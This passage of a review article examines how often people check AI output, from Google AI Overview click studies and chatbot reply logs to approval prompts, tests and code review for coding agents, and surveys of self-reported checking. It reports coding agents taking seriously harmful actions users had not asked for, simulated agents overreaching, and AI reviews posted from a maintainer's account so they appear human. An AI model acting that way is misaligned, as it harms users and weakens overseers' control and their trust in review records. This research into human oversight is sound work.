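| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | No clear change in clicks | Higher | Lower |
| Links without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Clicks on 28% of answers, with no comparison possible | Lower | No clear change |
| Contradiction in the explanation (Kim and colleagues) | No clear change in clicks | Lower | Not measured |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" (Kıyak and colleagues) | Not measured | No change in advice-taking | – |
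| Warning about AI as a source (Spearing and colleagues) | Not measured | No clear change in the influence of false claims | – |
| Disclaimer asking users to verify (Bo and colleagues) | Not measured | Lower on logic questions, mostly no clear change on jars | No clear change |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | Not measured | Lower on logic questions, no clear change on jars | No clear change on logic questions, higher on jars by the strictest measure |
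| "I'm not sure, but..." (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | – | Lower | – |
| One uncertainty percentage (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Diagram with percentages (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Description of where the AI fails (Cabrera and colleagues) | Better error detection | Better decisions about when to rely on the AI | – |
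| Factuality indicators (Warren and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

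## What users of AI search and chatbots do

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Usage records cover far more questions, which people asked for their own reasons, but they rarely show which answers were wrong or what users did away from the screen.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages, usually with links to sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes how 900 American adults responded to these summaries. They had agreed to let Pew track their browsing, and in March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced a summary.

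Pew classified what people did after each visit to a results page:

| Next action | Visits to pages with an AI summary | Visits to pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | About 65% | About 69% |

The last row is the remainder after the other three. All the percentages are shares of visits to results pages, not of people or searches. The panel made 91,121 visits, including returns to the same page and repeated searches. If about 18% of those visits had a summary, the 1% is roughly 160 clicks on cited sources by the whole panel in a month.

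Searches that produce summaries also differ from other searches. Google produced a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words, but for 53% of searches of ten words or more. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used the same data and adjusted for query length and form and for differences between people. People still clicked less on pages with a summary, although the gap was smaller for longer queries. Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that the summaries caused people to click less.

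Pew's method probably missed some clicks. The researchers had a list of the addresses each person visited, so they reran every search in April and looked for the person's next address among the links that came up. If Google's results had changed since March, a real click on a source would count as going to another site. They also collected only the first three links in each summary.

Some users see no source to check. On a phone, Google may hide the sources until the user taps "Show more". In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the AI Overviews for 327 of 3,481 medical questions (9.4%) cited no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite a source when the question was longer, more complex or riskier, so links were missing more often when a check would be more useful.

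*Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, from The Decoder, describes a usability study of 69 people in which click rates on summary links were higher, at 7.4% on desktop computers and 19% on phones. But those participants were thinking aloud while software recorded their screens.

### An experiment that removed AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether AI Overviews themselves reduce clicks. They recruited 1,065 Americans who mainly used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

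The two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% triggered an overview. The extension recorded when a search triggered an overview, even if it hid the overview from the user.

| Searches | Clicks to outside websites per search | Searches with no outside click |
|---|---|---|
| Overview triggered and shown | 0.38 | 72% |
| Overview triggered but hidden | 0.61 | 54% |
| No overview triggered, usual pages | 0.63 | 50% |
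| No overview triggered, extension set to hide | 0.66 | 47% |

Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by about 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups did not differ significantly. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. In a revised version of the paper, the reduction is 39.8%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. The revision also found no measurable difference in how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how often they returned to the search page.

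These click rates are about three times as high as Pew's. When an overview appeared, 28% of searches led to at least one outside page, compared with about 9% of visits in Pew's data. Without an overview, the figures were 50% and 15%. Because the ratio is similar with and without an overview, the difference probably comes from how the two teams counted clicks and whom they recruited. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly, counted by search instead of by visit, and studied only desktop computers. If Pew's method missed clicks on summary links to the same extent, the true rate of those clicks in its panel would be about 3% of visits instead of 1%.

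Agarwal and Sen studied traffic to publishers, not checking. Their preregistration, the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists clicks, scrolling and time on the page as the main outcomes. The result doesn't mean that overviews reduce checking by 38%, because when the extension hid the overview, people had no AI answer to check and opened pages to get an answer in the first place. Someone who used to open a page to find a film's release date, and now reads it in the overview, clicks less, but they weren't checking an AI answer before.

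The experiment bears indirectly on checking, because people who see an overview open fewer pages and so have fewer chances to come across a contradiction by accident. They may not notice any loss, since both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. But these ratings don't measure how many wrong answers each group ended up with.

Yazan and colleagues couldn't tell whether trust in AI makes people check less, because they measured trust only at the end. Agarwal and Sen asked about attitudes beforehand. When an overview appeared, participants with high trust in AI information made 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than the others, and participants who were comfortable with AI tools made 0.14 fewer. When overviews were hidden, these differences shrank to 0.02 and 0.01, although the change for trust could be due to chance. Existing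 attitudes therefore seem to affect whether people look beyond an AI answer.

A third group of 295 people got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched. They opened no outside page in 70% of searches, compared with 60% for people who got the usual results pages. However, many people in this group dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to rely on AI answers.

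### Replies to chatbot answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines what people type after a chatbot answers them. It covers 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, drawn from 98,007 conversations. The conversations came from two collections: ShareChat, which contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly, and WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to let researchers record.

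A language model, Qwen3-30B, sorted the replies into four groups:

- Checking replies asked for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- Challenging replies said that the answer was wrong or proposed a correction.
- Accepting replies carried on without doing either.
- The remaining replies did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation.

The first three groups contained 368,644 replies, and 28.7% of these were checking or challenging.

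Much of this is not verification, because a user who types "Are you sure?" is only asking the same system again. A challenge can be better evidence of verification. Someone who replies that the official notice gives a different date may well have read the notice, though they may also be relying on memory. Challenges were probably more common than checks. Among replies of all four kinds that came right after a user had accepted an answer, 8.2% were checks and 10.1% were challenges.

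The model's labels are fairly accurate. One person reviewed 200 replies from each of the first three groups without seeing the labels, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging ones and 81% of the accepting ones. If every reply mislabeled as accepting had checked or challenged the answer, the share of replies that did so would be about 40% instead of 28.7%.

A bigger problem is that the data leave out any answer that ends a conversation, because it has no reply to pair with. With an average of five pairs per conversation, about one answer in six would be missing if every conversation ended with an answer. Conversations with only one answer are missing altogether. The last answer is often the one the user goes on to use, but the data don't show whether the user then left to look something up or pasted the answer into an email. Earlier in a conversation, a user who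 checks a claim elsewhere and comes back satisfied counts as accepting it.

Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies. In the top tenth, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the time. This group included 14.0% of technical conversations and 5.2% of writing conversations. The pattern resembles the result of Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where some people always checked and others never did. But Biswas and Lin compared conversations rather than people, and a chatbot that keeps making mistakes in one conversation would also produce this pattern.

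Users didn't clearly question answers less as models improved, although most accounts of checking predict that they would. In WildChat, the share of replies that checked or challenged an answer ranged from 20.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% for a version of the later GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because people used the models at different times and may have given the newer ones harder tasks.

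### What the answers gave users to check

Biswas and Lin also found that, of the 368,644 answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A user who reads "research suggests" without a link has no page to open, but may still find the claim more convincing.

Both figures are uncertain. In a sample of about 20 answers, the software that searched for authority language was right about two thirds of the time, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% includes only web addresses that survived in the transcripts. Perplexity, an AI search engine, normally displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the data contain an address, so the transcripts presumably lack many links that users saw.

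Users were more likely to question an answer that contained a web address. After Biswas and Lin adjusted for factors including the platform, topic and length of the answer, the ratio of checking replies to accepting ones was 1.73 times as high when the answer had an address, and the ratio of challenging replies to accepting ones was 1.86 times as high. Links may prompt people to ask questions, but it could also be that users who are already doubtful ask for a source, get an answer with a link, and keep asking.

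The user's task and the stage of the conversation predicted the user's reply better than features of the answer's wording did, but both predicted it poorly. They scored 0.59 and 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When a chatbot produces a finished document or program

Anthropic counted conversations instead of replies in its AI Fluency Index. The table gives the share of conversations in which a user did each thing at least once. "Finished output" means code, a document, an interactive tool or something similar.

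| Behaviour | All 9,830 conversations | 1,209 with finished output | 8,621 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Noticed missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

When Claude produced a finished output, users fact-checked it 3.7 percentage points less often, a 40% drop from the rate in other conversations. They were also more likely to refine the work over several messages (94.1% against 84.5%). In the sample as a whole, people who refined the work questioned Claude's reasoning more often than people who didn't (17.9% against 3.2%), so a lack of back-and-forth can't explain why users questioned finished outputs less.

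Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no further scrutiny, and that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the layout of an app. Someone who asked for a web page can also open it and see whether the buttons work, which is more informative than asking Claude.

The 8.7% rate and Biswas and Lin's 28.7% measure different things. The 8.7% covers only fact-checking, which is just one of the behaviours that Biswas and Lin would count. Between 20.3% and 44.8% of conversations included at least one of Anthropic's three behaviours, depending on how much the behaviours overlapped.

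The denominators differ too. A conversation counts if the behaviour happens once, so longer conversations have more chances to count. If each reply had an independent 28.7% chance of checking or challenging, the share of five-reply conversations with at least one such reply would be

1 − 0.713⁵ = 0.82, or 82%

The real share would be lower, because these replies cluster in certain conversations. Anthropic's sample also excludes brief exchanges, in which users had little chance to question anything. A Claude model did the classification, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it.

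### Why clicks are a poor measure of checking

People open pages for many reasons other than checking. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, when the overview was hidden and so there was nothing to check, 46% of searches still led to an outside page. Someone who reads a summary about running shoes and clicks a link may just want to buy a pair.

A missing click is just as hard to interpret. Many searches are like the question about the bus to the museum, where checking would take more effort than it would save. Some users know enough about the subject to judge the answer themselves. Others may compare the summary with the short extracts that Google shows under the ordinary results, which doesn't require a click.

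Users can also check by searching again or by typing in the address of a site they trust. Pew counted these actions in the same categories as unrelated browsing, and those categories together made up about 65% of visits to pages with a summary. If one in ten of those actions were a check, 1,000 visits would include 65 such checks and 10 clicks on links in the summary, so a study that counted only the clicks would miss most of the checking.

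The low click rate limits how many errors people can catch by opening cited links. Suppose 5% of summaries are wrong, so 1,000 visits include 50 wrong summaries. At Pew's rate, users would click a link in the summary on 10 of the 1,000 visits. Even if all 10 clicks were on wrong summaries, users would open no cited source for the other 40. If the true click rate were 3%, the best case would still leave 20. Real users probably check far fewer of the wrong summaries than this, because in most experiments that compared the two, people opened sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. If people catch most errors in AI summaries, they must do so without opening the cited links.

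Researchers could test whether people check selectively in ordinary use by using a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's to save the text of each overview and the pages a person opened afterwards. They could then grade a sample of the overviews for accuracy and see whether people opened relevant pages more often after the wrong ones. They would also have to ask some participants why they opened a page, since the browsing record alone wouldn't show whether someone was checking the overview or just curious.

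## What programmers do with tests, code review and approval prompts

Programmers should be especially likely to check AI output, because they have better means of doing so than most people. They can run the code and see whether it works, which nobody can do with a legal argument. Once someone has written a test, running it again takes almost no effort, so c in the cost-benefit model is close to zero. Many teams also expect a second person to read every change before it goes into the product.

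Much AI-written code now comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands for the programmer, sometimes for an hour at a stretch. The programmer may get a plan to approve before the work starts, permission prompts for single commands during it, and finished code at the end. Programmers can catch mistakes at each of these points, but they treat them differently.

### Approvals in Claude Code

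Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Nearly half of command-line users had also written their own rules allowing certain commands. Many of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.

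The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A perfectly careful user rejects only those two and approves 99.8% of the prompts. Someone who rejects 30 prompts at random approves 97%, and has a 94% chance of approving both dangerous commands. So we can learn almost nothing from the approval rate about how many dangerous commands people stop. The rate also excludes every command that users had exempted in advance.

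The 39% also needs careful interpretation. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have just thought of something they left out of their request, whereas they have little to disagree with in a command to list the files in a folder. Still, someone who rejects a plan has presumably read at least part of it.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic avoided the problem of safe commands by showing people a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

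Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far, but fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If testers had kept up the early rate of 17%, about 179 of them would have caught the command instead of 143. The number who missed it would have fallen by only 4%, from 910 to about 874. Most testers were approving without much scrutiny from early on.

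The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful to begin with, unless the vendor timed the swap at random. The vendor recorded only whether a tester approved the command, so its data don't distinguish testers who never read the prompt from those who read it and didn't recognise the danger.

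Testers had little reason to care what they approved, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not have touched anything of their own. In the cost-benefit model, L was close to zero, so a tester who reasoned this way could approve everything without making a mistake. Programmers may look harder when the files are theirs, but they also have deadlines and, over months, see far more than 50 harmless prompts, which may make them look less carefully.

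Anthropic also had an interest in a low score for human reviewers, because it published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. It designed the test and decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, and the result is so low that a moderate bias would not change its meaning. But 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands at work.

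Anthropic re-examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. Either a person approved these actions or a rule let them through. The sample contained only flagged sessions and a model graded them, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens overall.

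### A higher catch rate when bad actions are common

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much better result from people with no professional software background. The 113 participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, and a third relied on automated review.

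The 35 people who set standing rules, four each, faced 245 overreaching actions in total. They blocked about 40% of these, and the other 148 went ahead. People who decided on every action blocked roughly 60%.

The gap between 60% and 13.6% has several possible causes. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were overreaching, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. They also saw only 18 prompts and had just practised judging examples of each kind of action. In ordinary programming, dangerous commands are presumably very rare, and people searching X-ray images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

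Yan's results also suggest that seeing fewer prompts does not make people careful. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, yet more overreach got through. Participants mostly chose "ask" as their rule, which meant they had to decide later, and then they said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

### Watching and interrupting

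Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Meanwhile the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

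Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay. It is less clear that interruptions can replace approvals as protection against a dangerous command. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These problems develop over minutes, whereas a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone reacts.

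Users object much more often after a coding agent finishes a turn than during it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. That is well above the 28.7% of chatbot replies that Biswas and Lin classed as checking or challenging, although the categories differ. A user who writes that the login page still crashes has checked the program by trying it, but may not have read any code.

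The same logs record what happened to the code. About 59% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Developers left out or deleted about 30%, agents overwrote another 8%, and people rewrote the remaining 3% or so by hand. So these developers often threw AI-written code away but seldom edited it. In the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a larger share of the agent's lines survived, 65%. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the code was better or that people looked at it less. Their developers were early adopters, so others may behave differently.

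### Running the code and testing it

Developers test AI-written code fairly often when researchers are watching. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants used an agent to work on 33 issues (bug reports or feature requests) and ran tests or examined the logs themselves in 21 of them (64%). They usually followed the agent's work as it happened and then read its explanation or the diff, a display of the lines added and removed. For 23% of prompts, watching was their only check. They asked the agent to run tests in only 16% of prompts.

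Running a program is a weaker check than running tests, because a script that averages the wrong column of a spreadsheet can finish without an error message. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 52.8% of scientists' answers about how they check AI-written code mentioned running it, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite.

AI-written changes come with tests about as often as other changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 42.9% of pull requests involving an agent included tests, compared with 40.0% of those with no sign of one. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project, which someone with authority over the project merges or rejects.) Agents more often added new tests, while people more often changed or deleted existing ones.

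These figures count tests in the change, not people who looked at the results. A test written by the agent can also share the agent's mistake. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over $100 and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly $100. If it also writes a test that expects free delivery at $100, the faulty code will pass. A programmer who sees all the tests pass has less reason to look further than if there had been no tests. A change without new tests may still have been tested, because many projects automatically run their existing tests on every change.

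### Pull requests with no human comment

Code review leaves a public record on GitHub, a website where programmers share projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in fairly popular projects. They compared these with pull requests written by people in the projects where the data included both. The last row of the table shows their count of human comments divided by the number of pull requests. The count excludes commands to agents and other tools but includes remarks as short as "thanks".

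| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| By AI tools only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| With at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per 100 pull requests | 21 | 43 | 74 |

In the first column, 84% of agents' pull requests have no visible human involvement. This has more to do with the kind of project than with how reviewers respond to AI, because within the same projects, people took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. In the projects where that comparison wasn't possible, people took part in only about 10% of agents' pull requests. Some of those projects may have only one active developer, with no colleague to review the code.

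The content of people's comments did differ. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Actual review comments were correspondingly rarer. However, Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and small changes need less discussion.

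A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a reviewer can read a change and merge it without commenting. Many pull requests without comments are also never merged, so they add no unreviewed code to the project. More relevantly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's were merged with no recorded human review. Skipping review was common before agents, and agents seem to have made it only slightly more common.

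Often the only person in the discussion of an agent's code is the one who gave the agent the task. Whether their review is independent depends on whether the agent counts as the code's author or as a tool the person used to write it. If it is a tool, the person is reviewing their own work without a second reader.

Other evidence points to stricter treatment of agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all from a system called Devin, with 953 by people in the same five projects.

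| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone else | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

About 8% of agents' pull requests were merged without anyone else's approval (0.65 × 0.12), compared with about 29% of people's (0.47 × 0.61). This is mostly because people usually merged their own changes when they lacked approval, whereas an agent with its own account had to wait for someone to act. In one project, the same code deletion was merged under a human author but stalled under a bot account.

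This safeguard disappears when an agent works through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes this at a financial technology startup, where the approval record served as evidence of compliance. Records of comments have the same weakness. In one of the five projects in *Merged, Not Measured*, AI agents reviewed 220 of 283 agents' pull requests and posted the reviews from a maintainer's account. On 162 of those 220, the review was the only comment from anyone but the author. Researchers who identify bots by their account names would count these reviews as human.

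Visible human involvement also varies by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible feedback or corrections by a reviewer in 79.1% of 364 merged pull requests read by hand. A person had visibly intervened in 1 of 167 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 29 of 49 from GitHub's Copilot. Without Codex, the share with visible human involvement rises from 15% to 28%. Codex users may be no less careful, since they could have corrected the code privately before opening the pull request.

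When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to rush it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

### Plans and failures against one-line prompts

The rates below measure how often people respond, not how many mistakes they find. They come from different products and groups of people, and only the last row has a companion test with planted errors.

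| What the programmer judges | What the programmer sees | How often people respond |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Steps, before the work starts | 39% rejected |
| A finished turn | A result, an error message or a diff | Objections after about 46% of prompts |
| A pull request | A description and the full diff | Visible human involvement in 16% to 30% |
| A single command | Usually one line of code | 3% rejected |

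The gap between plans and commands also exists within individuals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who said they carefully review most AI-written code, 61% also said they often approve some kinds of action without a close look.

Part of the reason is that a prompt to approve a command gives people less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and diffs contain the most information of any approval request, while most prompts in products show a raw command on one line. Reading that line carefully may not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever is in that file. In the cost-benefit model, d is low for such a prompt unless the user opens the file,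 and then c is no longer small. Of the 290 reports about agents and users' files that the paper analyses, 31 involved a prompt that showed the command without its effect, and 80 involved a user who had switched to automatic approval.

Programmers check approval prompts less carefully when the prompts are repetitive. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Their repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline more than trust in the agent. But an agent usually presents a plan only once per task, when the programmer has to think about the task anyway, and objecting then can prevent an hour of wasted work.

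Programmers also say they check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reviewed code for customers more strictly than code for internal use or experiments. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) was happy with "letting the agent just run wild" when building a prototype. That is sensible if the prototype never becomes the product. Others in the same study complained that they had to reread all the code after every correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. So the effort of checking, c, can be small for the first check and still add up over ten rounds.

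Programmers notice a failing test or a crash because they can't easily carry on without dealing with it, but they can more easily miss faults that don't interrupt their work. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected at about the same rate whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left nearly all of it to the agent. But a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when the two shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, and such scanners raise false alarms. Still, a program with a security hole usually runs normally, so users who object only to visible failures won't object to it.

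## What people say about their own checking

Surveys can count checks that leave no record, as when a programmer reads a change carefully and then accepts it without comment.

### How many people say they always check

The share of people who say they always check AI outputs ranges from about 1% to 68%, depending on the sample and the question. At the low end, only 14 of the 1,000 American AI users in the survey by Warren and colleagues said they always verify chatbot responses. Three other surveys got much higher figures:

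- Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. The results below cover the 187 who used language models.
- Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 people in technology jobs, mostly software engineers, who answered in October 2025.
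- Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questioned 153 people from online technology communities. About 70% were students and 67% used chatbots daily.

| Survey | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | How often they verify chatbot responses | Always 1.4%, never 3.9% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Whether they verify what the model tells them | Always 38%, selectively 51%, never 11% |
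| Sonar | "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" | 48% completely agreed |
| Pyae | "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it" | 67.3% agreed, 10.5% disagreed |
| Pyae | "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?" | Facts 68.0%, numbers 51.6%, work output 47.7%, creative ideas 36.6% |

The samples differ, but the wording probably matters at least as much. It is easier to claim to always verify facts than to claim to always verify everything. Pyae's last question is also worded as if people always verify something, although 8.5% answered that they rarely verify.

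Ryser and colleagues showed participants a false AI answer, which may have made some of them more inclined to say that they check. A few participants said they verified everything but also admitted that they relied on AI summaries uncritically.

Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In Ryser's own survey, only 11% of participants never check, but 62% either never check or check selectively, and so rely on some unverified output. The two surveys agree if the employees meant that they sometimes skip checks.

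In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers "completely" agreed that they always check AI-assisted code. Another 27% apparently agreed somewhat, and they presumably check most of the time. In the same survey, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing or correcting AI output. Sonar counts only the 48% when it concludes how many developers always check, and it sells software that checks code, so it benefits if checking looks rare.

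Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that 75% of developers wanted a second opinion from a person because they mistrusted AI answers. That figure doesn't show how often developers check AI code, or whether they ask for a second opinion before each commit.

### Reported and recorded clicks

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. Across the six countries, 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. Of these, 33% said they always or often click through to the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

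In Pew's browsing records, by contrast, people clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had a summary. The Reuters Institute describes its results as "broadly in line" with Pew's. The two figures seem to conflict because the Reuters figure is a share of people, while Pew's is a share of visits.

The difference matters a lot. Pew's 900 participants made roughly 16,400 visits to pages with a summary in a month, or about 18 each. If every visit had an independent 1% chance of a click on a cited source, the share of people who clicked at least once would be

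1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 0.17, or 17%

So the same behaviour could produce a figure of 1% or 17%, and a longer period would raise the second figure further.

This can't explain the whole gap, because the Reuters respondents were describing a habit. Suppose that everyone sees the same number of summaries, and that clicking "often" means clicking a link in at least one summary out of five. With an overall click rate of 1%, the largest possible share of people who click often is

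0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05, or 5%

If Pew's method missed many clicks and the true click rate is 3%, at most 15% of people could be clicking often, which is still less than half of the 33% who said they do. At the rate Pew measured, 33% of people could be clicking often only if "often" meant about 3 summaries in 100.

The rest of the gap could come from overstatement or from a different understanding of the question. People may want to seem careful, and they may not remember whether a page they opened came from the summary or from the ordinary results below it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 28% of searches with a visible overview led to some outside page. The Reuters answers would fit that rate if people who click often opened a page after 60% of summaries and people who click sometimes did so after 20%:

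0.33 × 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.20 = 0.27

People probably overstate how often they open the sources an AI summary cites, but their reports of how often they open any page at all may be fairly accurate. The comparison is also rough because the Pew study and the Agarwal and Sen study covered only Americans, and the Reuters figures leave out people who hadn't noticed an AI answer, who are unlikely to have checked one.

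A later survey shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents in 27 countries and territories said that they always or often click from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the share among those users is about 44% (4 ÷ 9), or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding. The Decoder reported the 4% figure under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources".

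Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they want more detail, and 44% want to verify facts, according to The Decoder, so many of those clicks aren't checks. If regular clickers have the same motives as other clickers, about a fifth of people who get news from chatbots click regularly and do so at least partly to verify (0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19).

People also report high rates when they predict their own behaviour. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of the UK public for a publishers' association. In it, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, as did 34% of people using a Google search with an AI Overview. If each respondent was judging a single response, these figures are closer to a rate per search than the Reuters figures are, but they still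 record only what people expect to do.

### What the same people say and do

Comparing each person's answers with a record of what that person did would be a better test. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest, and it shows no sign of widespread overstatement. Only 33 participants said they always checked, while 82 opened a non-AI page on all six questions. These are totals for the whole group, so some of the 33 may still have exaggerated. Participants had also just finished a task they knew was recorded, so they had less opportunity to misremember or exaggerate than someone describing a general habit.

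Two smaller studies suggest that people check AI outputs less than they intend to or think they should. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in a web browser. The students commonly said they would need to check answers with real-world consequences. But for matters of fact, they usually thought it was enough for an answer to have a citation.

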